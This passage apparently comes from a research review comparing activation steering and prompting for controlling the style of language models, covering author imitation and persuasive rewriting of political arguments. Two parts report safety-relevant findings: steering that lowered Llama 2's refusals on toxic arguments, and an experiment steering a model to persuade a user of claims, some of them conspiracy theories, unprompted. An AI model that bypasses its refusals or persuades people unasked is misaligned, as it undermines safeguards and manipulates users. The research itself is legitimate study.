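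Sentiment, topic and readability all responded to steering. Toxicity hardly increased until the steering strength λ was above 2, where the text was already breaking down. The models' safety training probably explains this resistance. Quality fell substantially for every model when λ was above 2 or below −2. The models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. Larger models withstood stronger steering before their text degraded.

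Invented facts were much more common when the target was sentiment than when it was readability, probably because changing the sentiment often requires changing the content. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity to the human summaries stayed stable up to a steering strength of 1.5 for sentiment, but dropped sharply above 1 for toxicity.

Braun and colleagues compared steering to prompting with instructions such as "using simple and easy to understand language". The table shows the average results on news articles for the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion weights. A higher readability score means more difficult text.

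| Target | No control | Prompt | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More positive (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| More about the topic (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Simpler language | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

Strong steering had a much larger effect than the prompt on sentiment and topic. For simpler language, the prompt and moderate steering were equally effective, and doubling the steering strength λ made the text slightly harder again. For more difficult language, the prompt reached 7.19, while steering reached 6.52 at λ = 1 and 6.69 at λ = 2. So even on a very small model, steering had no advantage in changing language difficulty, the clearest case of style. On larger models, the two methods were about equally effective overall, and prompting had almost no effect on text quality.

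A simplified summary should use different words from a standard human summary, so a lower similarity score may reflect the requested change rather than a mistake. Automatic scores can also miss subtle invented facts. Repetition and a sharp rise in perplexity are clearer signs of damaged text.

Braun and colleagues also tested a way to prevent overshooting. They skipped steering at any token where the activation was already further towards the target than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the effect, so it did not remove the trade-off.

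### Using a prompt and a vector together

Combining steering with prompting often works better than either method alone. When Braun and colleagues combined them on Gemma 3 12B, a steering strength (λ) of 0.5 shifted sentiment by about half a point in either direction, while steering alone needed about 1.5 for the same shift. Since damage to the text increases with λ, reaching the target at a lower strength should produce better text.

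For readability, combining a prompt with a steering vector produced an obvious change of style. In an article about the US debt limit, the World Bank's president warned of a global economic disaster. Llama 3.2 3B with a prompt and vector for difficult language described the United States as "precipitating a global economic calamity". With a prompt and vector for simple language, it wrote that the country was "close to causing a big economic problem". Both versions kept the warning's central point.

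When Braun and colleagues steered a small Qwen model towards a topic, adding a prompt made the summaries less similar to the human ones than steering alone did, especially at steering strengths (λ) above 1. The benefit of adding a prompt comes from using a lower λ, and disappears if λ stays high. Overall, the researchers found that moderate steering with a prompt gave the best balance between control and quality.

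Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of formatting instructions provide independent evidence for combining steering with prompting. They used 12 types of instruction, such as writing without commas or putting the answer in quotation marks. A program checked whether the model had followed the instruction, and an LLM judge scored coherence. The table shows the results for token-specific steering at one layer. Its last two columns give the coherence of the prompted and combined answers.

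| Model | Steering | Prompt | Both | Coherence, prompt | Coherence, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 62.8% | 72.5% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.9% | 66.8% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 61.8% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.1% | 85.7% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Adding the vector to the prompt raised accuracy by between 7 and 24 percentage points. Coherence barely fell on Gemma-2-9B and fell most on Mistral, by six points. Three of the four models followed fewer instructions with the vector alone than with the prompt, so the vector can be useful alongside a prompt even when it can't replace one well.

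A more extreme case supports this. A constant vector at one layer of Gemma-2-2B had no visible effect on its own: the model obeyed 10.7% of instructions with the vector and 10.6% without it. Combined with the prompt, the vector raised the share of instructions obeyed from 66.8% to 74.2%. This may be because the prompt supplies the details of the instruction and the vector makes the model more likely to act on them.

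Some of steering's failures without a prompt came from instructions that contain a number or a specific phrase, such as how many sections to write. With these instructions excluded, token-specific steering at every layer beat prompting on three of the four models. Phi-3-mini followed 78.8% of the remaining instructions with steering and 67.6% with prompting. Gemma-2-9B did better with prompting, following 85.4% compared with 78.1% with steering.

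Both experiments show that a vector can improve on one plain instruction, but neither tested whether a better prompt would have done as well. Braun and colleagues used no examples in their prompts, so their results do not show whether a vector would still help when added to a good few-shot prompt.

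## Experiments on imitating an individual author

Examples matter most in a prompt when the target is one person's writing. One word is enough to ask for a formal answer, but a model cannot write like a little-known engineer without some of the engineer's texts. It may then copy the topics and phrases in those texts instead of the style. Steering can reduce this risk by subtracting much of the topic, but its gains in experiments so far have mostly been small, and much of what the tests count as style is content.

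### Why one person's style is hard to prompt

Language models are bad at putting a style into words. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) had models answer questions under known style instructions, such as "Use antithesis for effect", and then asked a language model to describe the style of the answers. Its descriptions matched the true instructions less well than instructions drawn at random from the same collection did. The random instructions had some advantage because they were in the same format as the true ones, but a useful description should still have matched better.

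Kim and Jurgens also trained a network that turns a style embedding, a list of numbers representing a text's style, into an instruction. When a model followed these instructions, its output matched the style of human-written texts more closely than when it read the texts and imitated them. A style may therefore be easier to express in words than a model's own descriptions suggest.

A longer description helps only in some respects. Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, had a model use four of a user's past texts to fill in a profile of 28 aspects of the user's style, including sentence length, hedging, metaphors and typical endings. They then compared text generated from the profile alone with text generated from the four past texts, across three models and three tasks. Text from the profile overlapped less with what the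 user actually wrote in all 27 comparisons. But an LLM judge scored its style higher in five of the nine combinations of model and task, and lower in only three. Text from the profile often followed the user's formatting better, but it used less of the user's vocabulary and usually covered less of the content. Overlap scores count vocabulary and content whether or not they are part of the user's style.

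Authors are also inconsistent. The model inferred from four abstracts that one engineer avoided personal pronouns, but another abstract by the same engineer used "we propose". *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested how well six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, imitated people who write reviews. Authors were easier to imitate when their own reviews were similar to each other, but an unusual style made no reliable difference.

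### Imitating scientists from three abstracts

In October 2026, Popp and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning by having Qwen3-4B write abstracts from outlines in the style of each paper's first author. They used AI and machine learning papers from 2022 or earlier, so that scientists rather than chatbots had written the real abstracts. One test covered 203 authors whose other papers were in the training data, and another covered 328 new authors.

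The zero-shot prompt contained only the outline and no information about the author. The few-shot prompt added three of the author's other abstracts. For manual steering, the researchers subtracted the activations for Qwen's own version of each example abstract from the activations for the real abstract, then added the average difference at layers 18 to 20. This also required the outlines of the three example papers, which no other method had.

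Two further methods used a trained network that took only the three abstracts as input. One method predicted a steering vector for each layer, and the other predicted an adapter for layers 18 to 20. An adapter is the small set of matrices that LoRA adds to a model's weights. Unlike a fixed vector, its effect depends on the token's activation.

The last method was ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Popp and colleagues had too few abstracts to train an adapter for each author, so they trained a single adapter for all authors. They trained it with the few-shot prompt, so the fine-tuned model still received three abstracts by the target author before generating text.

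### Measuring whether an abstract matches its author

To score style, the researchers trained a classifier on abstracts with known authors. For each new abstract, it finds the three most similar human-written ones and picks the author who wrote at least two of them. If all three have different authors, it picks the author of the most similar one. It identified the correct author for 53.2% of the 203 authors' real abstracts, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Imitations can hardly be expected to score higher than the authors' own abstracts, so 53.2% serves as a ceiling.

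The classifier also identified the author of 31.0% of the zero-shot abstracts, although the model had no information about the author when it wrote them. The classifier identified these authors from the topic alone. A method must therefore score above 31.0% to provide evidence of style, which leaves a range of only 22.2 percentage points, or 45 abstracts.

The table shows the share of abstracts whose author was correctly identified, with the number of abstracts in brackets. It also shows how often an LLM judge preferred the generated abstract to the author's real one.

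| Method | Correct author, 203 known authors | Preferred to real abstract | Correct author, 328 new authors | Preferred to real abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 31.0% (63) | 97.9% | 22.9% (75) | 97.4% |
| Few-shot | 28.1% (57) | 91.5% | 18.3% (60) | 90.2% |
| Manual steering | 34.5% (70) | 94.3% | 26.2% (86) | 95.1% |
| Predicted vectors | 35.0% (71) | 89.6% | 28.4% (93) | 87.5% |
| Predicted adapters | 36.5% (74) | 91.3% | 31.4% (103) | 95.5% |
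| LoRA | 49.8% (101) | 38.1% | 37.5% (123) | 39.0% |
| Real abstracts | 53.2% (108) | – | 41.5% (136) | – |

For the known authors, manual steering gained only seven abstracts over the zero-shot prompt, and the two kinds of steering differed by one abstract. With 203 abstracts, two equally good methods could easily differ by seven by chance. The ranking was the same for the new authors, which makes it more credible. The predicted adapters gained 28 abstracts there, which is less likely to be due to chance.

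### Why the examples made the prompt worse

The few-shot prompt scored below the zero-shot prompt in both tests, by six abstracts in the first and 15 in the second. Popp and colleagues suspect that the instruction to imitate pulled the model towards a generic academic tone. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because as well as the author's style it asked for an abstract that was "objective, concise, and impactful", which describes the standard style of the field.

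The examples did contain useful information. LoRA used the same prompt and the same three abstracts, and the classifier recognised the author of 101 abstracts instead of 57. Without training, Qwen3-4B seems not to have used this information. However, some of LoRA's gain could come from the fine-tuned model reusing phrases from the examples. With the predicted adapters, the model that wrote the abstract never saw the examples, so it could not copy from them.

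### Whether fine-tuning ruins the text

LoRA closed 38 abstracts of the 45-abstract gap between the zero-shot prompt and the ceiling, but its preference rate was 38.1%, compared with 97.9% for the zero-shot prompt. This difference overstates how much worse LoRA's abstracts are. LLM judges tend to favour text written by language models, which would explain why the judge nearly always preferred the zero-shot abstract to the scientist's own. A perfect imitation of the scientist would win only about half of its comparisons, so 50% is a better benchmark for LoRA. LoRA's rate is still below that, and Popp and colleagues found frequent repetition when they read its abstracts.

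The high rates for steering are correspondingly less impressive. If the judge prefers a steered abstract to the real one 94% of the time, the steered text has probably kept most of the features of a language model's prose that the judge favors. In this experiment, a successful imitation should lower the preference rate somewhat, even if nothing is wrong with the text.

The choice of layers also affects the comparison. When Popp and colleagues restricted the predicted vectors to layers 18 to 20, the same layers as the adapters, style accuracy fell by only two abstracts, while the preference rate rose from 89.6% to 97.5%. The adapters then led by five abstracts on style accuracy but had a lower preference rate. When manual steering added vectors at every layer, style accuracy in a preliminary test was 2.5%, probably because the shifts accumulated and disrupted the text.

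### Different vectors with the same score

Manual and predicted vectors produced almost equal scores, but Popp and colleagues found almost no similarity in their directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, was between −0.03 and −0.05 at the three layers, about what one would expect from unrelated vectors. The manual vectors also concentrated their effect in a few of their 2,560 numbers, while the predicted ones spread it over nearly all of them.

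This suggests that a method doesn't have to find one particular direction to imitate an author. It also means that researchers have to validate a new style vector by looking at the text it produces, because resemblance to an older vector isn't enough.

A less favourable explanation is that both kinds of vector might just move the text away from Qwen's usual style and towards human-written abstracts in general, without capturing the individual author's style. This could make the classifier's task easier for every author. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule this out. They could test it by generating an abstract for one author with another author's vector. If the classifier still recognised the first author just as often, the improvement would have little to do with individual style.

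When the researchers changed the content by having the LoRA model summarise a different scientist's paper in the target author's style, the classifier attributed only 0.3% of the results to the target author, no more than chance. The style score therefore depended on the topic, either because the model failed to carry the style over to a new subject or because the classifier could not recognise the style without the usual subject.

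### When examples in a prompt do help

Few-shot prompting sometimes succeeds. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six models on the writing of 400 ordinary people. Each model received a summary of a text and five random examples of its author's writing, and had to write the text in that author's style. The researchers trained one kind of classifier to list the five most likely authors of a text and another to decide whether the imitation and the original had the same author. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

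| Type of text | Author in top five, zero-shot | Author in top five, five examples | Author in top five, real texts | Judged same author, zero-shot | Judged same author, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% | 86% | 96% |
| Reddit posts | 19% | 36% | 90% | 53% | 66% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% | 10% | 21% |

Examples helped with every type of text, and the other models showed the same pattern. The results for news articles are weak evidence about style, because the classifier recognised 88% of the journalists even when the model had no examples. Each journalist covered particular subjects, so the summary was almost enough to identify them. For blogs and Reddit posts, where people write more freely, the imitations still scored far below the real texts.

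Examples helped here but not with scientific abstracts, possibly because most of the models were larger than Qwen3-4B and because informal writing has visible habits to copy, such as unusual punctuation. Emails may also include a greeting or signature that identifies the sender.

Adding more examples made little difference. Wang, Tripto and colleagues varied the number from two to ten and saw hardly any change. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts for each author and got the best results with five. Choosing examples about the same topic did not help either. For emails, it reduced the share for which the right author ranked in the top five from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models, perhaps because similar texts show less of a writer's range.

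Patel and colleagues found the opposite. Examples on a related topic beat random ones in all 27 of their comparisons. But they measured overlap with the user's real text, which tends to increase when the examples cover the right subject. The examples that scored best may therefore not be the best for reproducing the user's style.

### Vectors from a user's past writing

Zhang, Liu and colleagues call their contrast between real and neutral texts StyleVector. It resembles the manual steering of scientific abstracts but can draw on a user's whole history instead of three texts. They tested it on Llama-2-7B, a chat model from 2023, and compared it with two common ways of personalising a model. One retrieves the two past texts most relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt. The other trains a separate LoRA adapter for each user.

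The table shows ROUGE-L scores for six tasks, comparing the model's output with what the user actually wrote. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between, and runs from 0 to 1.

| Task | No personalisation | Retrieved examples | LoRA for each user | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
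| Reddit posts | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Titles of papers | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Paraphrased tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

StyleVector came first on every task, though its lead was negligible for abstracts and headlines. The lead was clearest for tweets and titles, which are short, so a few matching words have a large effect on the score.

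Retrieved examples did worse than no personalisation on three of the six tasks, but this may be due to the old model. Patel and colleagues used the same kind of retrieval with newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano, on abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts. Retrieval improved ROUGE-L in all nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, ROUGE-L improved further with a prompt that told the model to work out the author's habits silently, write a draft and check it against the examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not compare their vectors with a prompt like this.

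One of their examples shows both the appeal of the method and the difficulty of interpreting it. A user who wrote about child safety liked headlines with a colon followed by "Tips for" or "What Parents Need to Know". For an article on internet safety, StyleVector produced "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". Prompting with retrieved examples produced "Talking to Your Teen About Online Safety: It's Time to Get Real", because the retrieved headlines were about similar subjects but not all in the user's favourite form.

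The colon is a matter of style. "Tips" is harder to classify because it describes both what the article offers and how the user likes to present it. When the researchers rewrote the old headlines without colons and computed a new vector, the result no longer had a colon but still included "tips".

### Separate vectors for different situations

People write differently in different situations, and a single vector averages these differences. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (July 2026) therefore uses one vector for each user's general habits and separate vectors for different kinds of request. The general vector comes from sparse autoencoder features averaged over the user's past texts. For a new request, the method adds the general vector and the vector for the most similar group of past requests at different layers.

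The method steered Llama-3-8B using five past texts for each of 200 users. It had the best ROUGE-L score on all four tasks, ahead of StyleVector, retrieved examples and LoRA trained for each user, although it practically tied with LoRA on one. For news headlines, it scored 0.164, compared with 0.152 for StyleVector and 0.113 for retrieved examples. Removing the general vector lowered the score to 0.138, while removing the vector for the kind of request lowered it only to 0.155.

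GPT-5 also rated how personal the texts were, from 1 (generic or unrelated output) to 5 (strong alignment with the user). The new method scored 1.99 to 2.16, StyleVector 1.85 to 2.02, and prompting with retrieved examples 1.29 to 1.49. Steering therefore beat this form of prompting, but even the best results were closer to generic text than to a convincing imitation.

For paper titles, adding retrieved examples halved the ROUGE-L score from 0.388 to 0.194, yet the judge found the titles more personal. A drop that large suggests that the prompted model had trouble with the task itself, so this result is a poor test of prompting in general. The overlap scores may also favour the new method, because it uses ROUGE-L to choose the past texts from which it builds some of its vectors.

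To test how much topic information remained in the vectors, the researchers changed the topics and lengths of the past texts before computing the vectors. Vectors built with the sparse autoencoder lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, so they probably contained less topic information, but they still contained some.

### Separate vectors for different aspects of style

In September 2026, Tran and colleagues used their combined vectors for tone, perspective, structure and figurative language to rewrite one person's text in another's style. Their tests included 3,600 pairs of Reddit texts and authors, along with tweets and longer posts.

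Their results for simple prompting show that a model can get a high style score by copying the author's text. When they showed Llama-3.2-3B the target author's posts and asked for a rewrite in that style, the style similarity was 0.849, compared with 0.656 for steering. But the rewrites were on average 23 times as long as the source, and their ROUGE-L overlap with the target author's posts was 0.591, compared with 0.039 for steering. The model was largely reproducing the posts it was supposed to learn from.

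Three other prompts, which had the model describe the target style before rewriting, avoided most of the copying. One described the same aspects of style that the vectors were meant to capture. Steering matched the target style better than all three prompts in every test, with both models and all three similarity measures. The advantage ranged from almost nothing to very large, depending on the measure. For Reddit posts rewritten by Qwen3-4B, steering scored 0.665 against the best prompt's 0.653 on one measure, and 0.678 against 0.533 on another. The best prompt preserved the meaning better than steering in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Letting the prompted model reason for longer made its style match worse.

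Human readers supported part of this result. Tran and colleagues showed people two rewrites, one from steering and one from TinyStyler, a small model trained for style transfer, and asked which better matched the target style. The readers chose steering 114 times and TinyStyler 71 times, with 25 ties. The texts were among the shortest available, and the readers did not compare steering with a prompt. For plain formality, where one vector should be enough, an LLM judge found steering and TinyStyler about equal. This fits the idea that separate aspects help mainly with more complicated styles.

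### What would count as capturing an author's style

An imitation should still be recognisable when the subject changes. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* therefore used about 2,100 words from three reviews as examples, then asked for a review on a topic that none of them covered, so that the model could not score well by repeating an author's usual subject. A zero-shot comparison is also needed to show how much of a score comes from content alone, and checking for overlap with the examples can reveal copying.

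No single measure of imitation is enough, because different measures can disagree. Wang, Tripto and colleagues used their two authorship classifiers, a statistical comparison of features such as sentence structure, and a detector of AI-written text. When they chose examples of about the same length as the target text, the detector classed 52% of the Reddit imitations as human, up from 11%, but the share that matched the right author's statistical profile fell from 72% to 57%.

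Experienced readers can notice things that these programs miss. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had three chatbots and trained creative writers imitate one of 50 well-known authors after reading 20 excerpts and a description of the style. Its main finding was that readers preferred the output of AI trained on the authors' books to the creative writers' work. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't have to cause the repetition that Popp and colleagues saw, though avoiding it may take a larger model and far more text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 30 living authors, which took on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting.

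## Experiments on rewriting arguments to persuade

Persuasiveness is an unusually difficult target for style control because it depends on the reader, whereas formality can be judged from the text alone. *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models* (El Baff, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2024) compared zero-shot prompting, one-shot prompting and steering as ways to make political arguments more persuasive. Steering and prompting produced similar scores on the same model. The two models used, ChatGPT and Llama-2-7b-chat, are now several generations old.

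### New wording for the same position

The task begins with an argument that failed to convince readers of a certain ideology, written by somebody who does not share it. A model must rewrite the argument so that it works better on those readers, without changing its content or its stance. El Baff and colleagues state this as two conditions:

E(rewrite) > E(original) and S(original, rewrite) ≥ τ

E is the argument's effectiveness for the target readers, S is the similarity in content, and τ is the lowest similarity that still counts as keeping the content.

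In their example, a debater who wants a law against abortion writes "u are taking away an unborns life". The rewrite for liberal readers replaces this with "it involves the termination of a potential life". The position stays the same, but the spelling, grammar and tone all change. If a liberal found the second version more convincing, it would be hard to know which change was responsible.

### Votes as evidence of persuasion

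The arguments come from debate.org, a website where two people debated a topic in writing, one for and one against. Users who voted on a debate recorded which side they agreed with before and after it, and many also stated their political ideology. An argument counts as effective for conservatives if a conservative voter disagreed with a non-conservative debater beforehand and agreed afterwards. If the voter disagreed both times, the argument counts as ineffective. The definition for liberals works the same way.

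Unlike most style datasets, these votes record whether people said they had changed their minds, but only 2.6% of debates with conservative voters and 3.6% of those with liberal voters had at least one vote reporting a change. The votes also apply to a debater's whole performance. El Baff and colleagues assume that every argument by a successful debater was effective, so a weak closing statement gets the same label as the argument that convinced the voter.

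The effective and ineffective arguments form two separate collections, and no ineffective argument is paired with an effective version of itself. Without such pairs, the researchers could not fine-tune a model to turn ineffective arguments into effective ones. Computing a steering vector requires only the average activation of each collection, which makes steering a natural choice for this kind of data.

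However, the collections can differ in content as well as style. El Baff and colleagues compared them and found that arguments that worked on liberals contained more words about family and home, while those that worked on conservatives contained more moral words such as "honor". Most of these differences were small, but they partly concern what people argued, so the vector can pick up content even though the task is to change only style.

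*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a later dataset of 1.57 million pairs of social media texts. The two texts in each pair have the same meaning, but one is more persuasive. Training on persuasion data made smaller models more persuasive, so steering is no longer the only practical way to use many examples.

### The prompts and the vector

El Baff and colleagues selected 500 ineffective arguments for each ideology and wrote five versions of the prompt. The basic version asked the model to paraphrase the argument into an effective one. Three others each added one instruction, either to preserve the content, to change only the style, or to address readers of the target ideology. The complete version included all three instructions.

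The one-shot prompts also contained a randomly chosen argument on the same topic that had been effective with the target readers, but they did not show the model how to rewrite an ineffective argument. Although the paper's abstract calls this few-shot prompting, each prompt had only one example because Llama 2 could take in just 4,096 tokens and some arguments were longer than 2,048. The experiment therefore does not show how well several examples would work.

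The researchers steered with the style-vector method of Konen and colleagues, using 1,000 target examples, the same layers (18 to 20) and a λ of 0.2 or 0.5. They steered only Llama-2-7b-chat because they had no access to ChatGPT's activations.

The steered model also received the same five prompts, so the comparison with zero-shot prompting tests whether adding a vector improves on prompting alone. It does not measure the vector's effect without a prompt.

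### Small differences between the methods

To score the rewrites, El Baff and colleagues trained a classifier for each ideology on arguments from other debates. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that the classifier labeled effective, for the basic prompt and for the best of the five.

| Model and method | Liberals, basic prompt | Liberals, best prompt | Conservatives, basic prompt | Conservatives, best prompt |
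|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, zero-shot | 44% | 48% | 19% | 20% |
| Llama 2, one-shot | 52% | 54% | 20% | 23% |
| Llama 2, steering, λ = 0.2 | 46% | 49% | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2, steering, λ = 0.5 | 45% | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 46% | 49% | 17% | 26% |
| ChatGPT, one-shot | 42% | 46% | 14% | 19% |

The one-shot figures for liberals follow the paper's text, because its results table seems to swap the two models' names. The 54% is listed under ChatGPT in the table, but the text attributes it to Llama 2. The rewrites in that row also differed more from the originals and varied more in their scores, as Llama 2's did elsewhere.

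On Llama 2, adding the vector changed the best zero-shot result by −3 to +1 percentage points. Adding one example to the prompt raised that result by six points for liberals and three for conservatives, so one example helped slightly more than the vector built from 1,000. But with at most 500 arguments for each method, most of these gaps could be due to chance. The one-shot rewrites for liberals were also slightly less similar to the originals than the steered ones at λ = 0.2 (median similarity 0.83 versus 0.85).

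The classifier is weak. Its macro-F1 score, which weights the rare effective arguments and the common ineffective ones equally, was 0.6, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored just under 0.4. It is better suited to showing a general trend than to ranking methods that differ by a few points.

The clearest trend was that all the methods raised the average score for liberal readers, usually by 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while most lowered it slightly for conservative readers. El Baff and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models lean left.

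Steering had a much larger effect on how often Llama 2 refused the task. When asked to rewrite toxic arguments for conservatives, the model refused 37% of the time with a zero-shot prompt but 14% with steering at λ = 0.5. For arguments that were not toxic, refusals fell from 21% to 5%. Because the researchers removed failed answers before scoring, the methods were scored on somewhat different arguments. The steered set probably contained more of the toxic ones, which may be harder to make persuasive.

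### What five readers preferred

El Baff and colleagues also asked three liberals and two conservatives to judge 100 arguments, 50 for each ideology. The readers saw each original with two rewrites, rated the texts from 1 to 5 and chose a favourite. Each of the 240 annotations records one reader's judgement of an original and its two rewrites.

| Readers and text | Effectiveness | Clarity | Consistency with original | Favourite |
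|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives: Llama 2, steered | 3.69 | 3.70 | 3.66 | 58% |
| Conservatives: ChatGPT, zero-shot | 3.36 | 3.43 | 3.38 | 39% |
| Conservatives: original | 2.20 | 2.31 | – | 3% |
| Liberals: Llama 2, one-shot | 3.32 | 3.53 | 2.97 | 42% |
| Liberals: ChatGPT, zero-shot | 3.51 | 3.68 | 3.80 | 50% |
| Liberals: original | 2.49 | 2.79 | – | 8% |

Readers on both sides strongly preferred the rewrites, including conservatives, for whom the classifier had found a slight decline. However, the readers knew which text was the original, because they had to judge how well the rewrites preserved its meaning. This may have encouraged them to see the rewrites as improvements.

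The 58% for the steered rewrites may not be due to steering, because the texts they were compared with came from a different model. Llama 2 wrote the steered texts with an instruction to change only the style, while ChatGPT wrote the others with an instruction about the readers' ideology. Llama 2 might have done just as well with the prompt alone. Liberals saw no steered texts, and the experiment included no comparison of steering with prompting on the same model.

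The two conservatives also agreed on their favourite only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A Pew Research Center political quiz classified one of them as a "stressed sideliner", a group that El Baff and colleagues place in the political centre. They acknowledge that the panel was small; they recruited volunteers because funding was limited.

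Language models playing the part of conservatives gave mixed results. GPT-4 chose ChatGPT's rewrite 50% of the time and the steered one 45%, whereas Mixtral, an open model, chose the steered one 45% of the time and ChatGPT's 36%. Both models preferred the rewrites to the originals.

### How much tidier grammar could explain

Rewriting careless text in standard English may make it seem more persuasive simply because it is easier to read. In the human ratings, effectiveness and clarity rose by similar amounts. The conservatives rated the steered texts 1.49 points higher than the originals for effectiveness and 1.39 points higher for clarity, and they rated ChatGPT's texts 1.16 and 1.12 points higher. The liberals' ratings show the same pattern. Clarity could explain most of the improvement, although readers who like a text may also rate it highly on every measure.

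Tidier grammar might also help explain why the classifier and the readers disagreed about conservatives. In the debate.org data, informal words such as "u", "lol" and "yeah" were slightly more common in arguments that had changed conservatives' minds. A classifier trained on these arguments could therefore give a text a lower score when a model replaces such words with formal English, even if readers find the result clearer. El Baff and colleagues did not test this explanation.

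The experiment did not include a third rewrite that corrected only spelling and grammar, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the instruction to persuade or the steering vector, rather than from tidier text. If readers had liked such a rewrite as much as the other two, the instruction and the vector would have added little.

### What prompts can do to persuasive language

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, come closer to providing this control, because they also had models paraphrase texts using prompts that didn't mention persuasion. They define persuasive language as a style that uses rhetorical devices to try to influence the reader, whether or not it succeeds.

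In one experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral to make short texts sound more or less persuasive while keeping about the same length. The texts included clickbait, propaganda, political debates, appeals for charity and discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. Three people with degrees in the arts or humanities compared the original and rewritten texts in each of the 2,697 pairs. They chose the text with more persuasive language and said how large the difference was.

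Prompts removed persuasive language more reliably than they added it. Readers' choices usually matched the instructions when a model was told to make a text less persuasive. They matched less often when it was told to make a text more persuasive, and no more often than chance on ChangeMyView, the source most like debate.org. Pauli and colleagues suggest that the jargon in these discussions was difficult for both the models and the readers.

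A plain paraphrase usually made the text less persuasive. On a scale from −3 to 3, readers rated the originals 1.13 points more persuasive on average than Llama 3's neutral paraphrases. But Pauli and colleagues had chosen texts that already used persuasive language, which a paraphrase can easily weaken. The result may not apply to badly written debate arguments, which have more to gain from being tidied up.

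Pauli and colleagues trained a scoring model on the human ratings and used it to compare system prompts that gave Llama 3 different roles. Its neutral paraphrases sounded much more persuasive when it was told it was a journalist for a tabloid than when it was told it was a journalist for a scientific magazine. When it played a right-wing politician, its language became more persuasive the more extreme the politician was. A prompt can therefore change how persuasive a text sounds without asking for persuasion or needing a steering vector.

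### A more polite buyer, but no clearly better deal

Steering can also change the language of a negotiation, which has a measurable outcome. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B as the buyer in simulated negotiations over second-hand goods, with Mistral-7B as the seller. To compute a difference in means, they wrote one cooperative and one uncooperative remark and had GPT-4 write at least ten more of each.

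To decide where to add the vector, the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates how much each activation contributes to a particular word. They gave the model unfinished replies to an offer, such as "That's definitely", which could continue with "possible" or "impossible". They then estimated which activations, if copied from one version of the conversation into another, would most change the choice of word. For negotiation, this identified layers 2 and 4, much earlier than the middle layers that worked best in most style experiments.

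The table compares the buyer's first steered response with its unsteered and prompted responses. The language percentages are the share of responses that contained each feature. The price gain is positive if the buyer paid less than in the original negotiation.

| Measure | No control | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| Apologies | 8% | 18% | 31% |
| Gratitude | 15% | 38% | 44% |
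| Direct wording | 48% | 30% | 19% |
| Price gain | −0.31% | 0.40% | 0.52% |

Steering made the buyer more indirect and apologetic than prompting did. The steered buyer also got a better price than the prompted one, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The two methods did not differ clearly in how often the seller agreed to a deal. Compared with the uncontrolled buyer, the steered buyer got a better price by less than one percentage point.

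The prompt and the vector also had different aims. The buyer's instructions in the prompt were to get the lowest possible price, remain polite and be ready to walk away. Chebrolu and colleagues based the vector on cooperative language, and they wrote by hand a cooperative remark suggesting a price of $70 and an uncooperative one insisting on $60. The vector could therefore have encoded a willingness to pay more as well as politeness.

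In longer negotiations, the seller had instructions to make a sensible counter-offer if the buyer was polite and gave good reasons. This should have favoured the steered buyer. Steering the buyer in both of its turns made it much more polite, but did not clearly improve price or agreement compared with no steering.

### Steering towards persuasion without asking for it

In the experiments on rewriting arguments, a prompt told the model to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion* (December 2025), Chang, Ho and colleagues tested whether steering could make a model try to persuade people without being asked. They presented Qwen2.5-7B with a simulated user who doubted one of 600 claims, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories. An LLM judge decided whether the model tried to convince the user that the claim was true.

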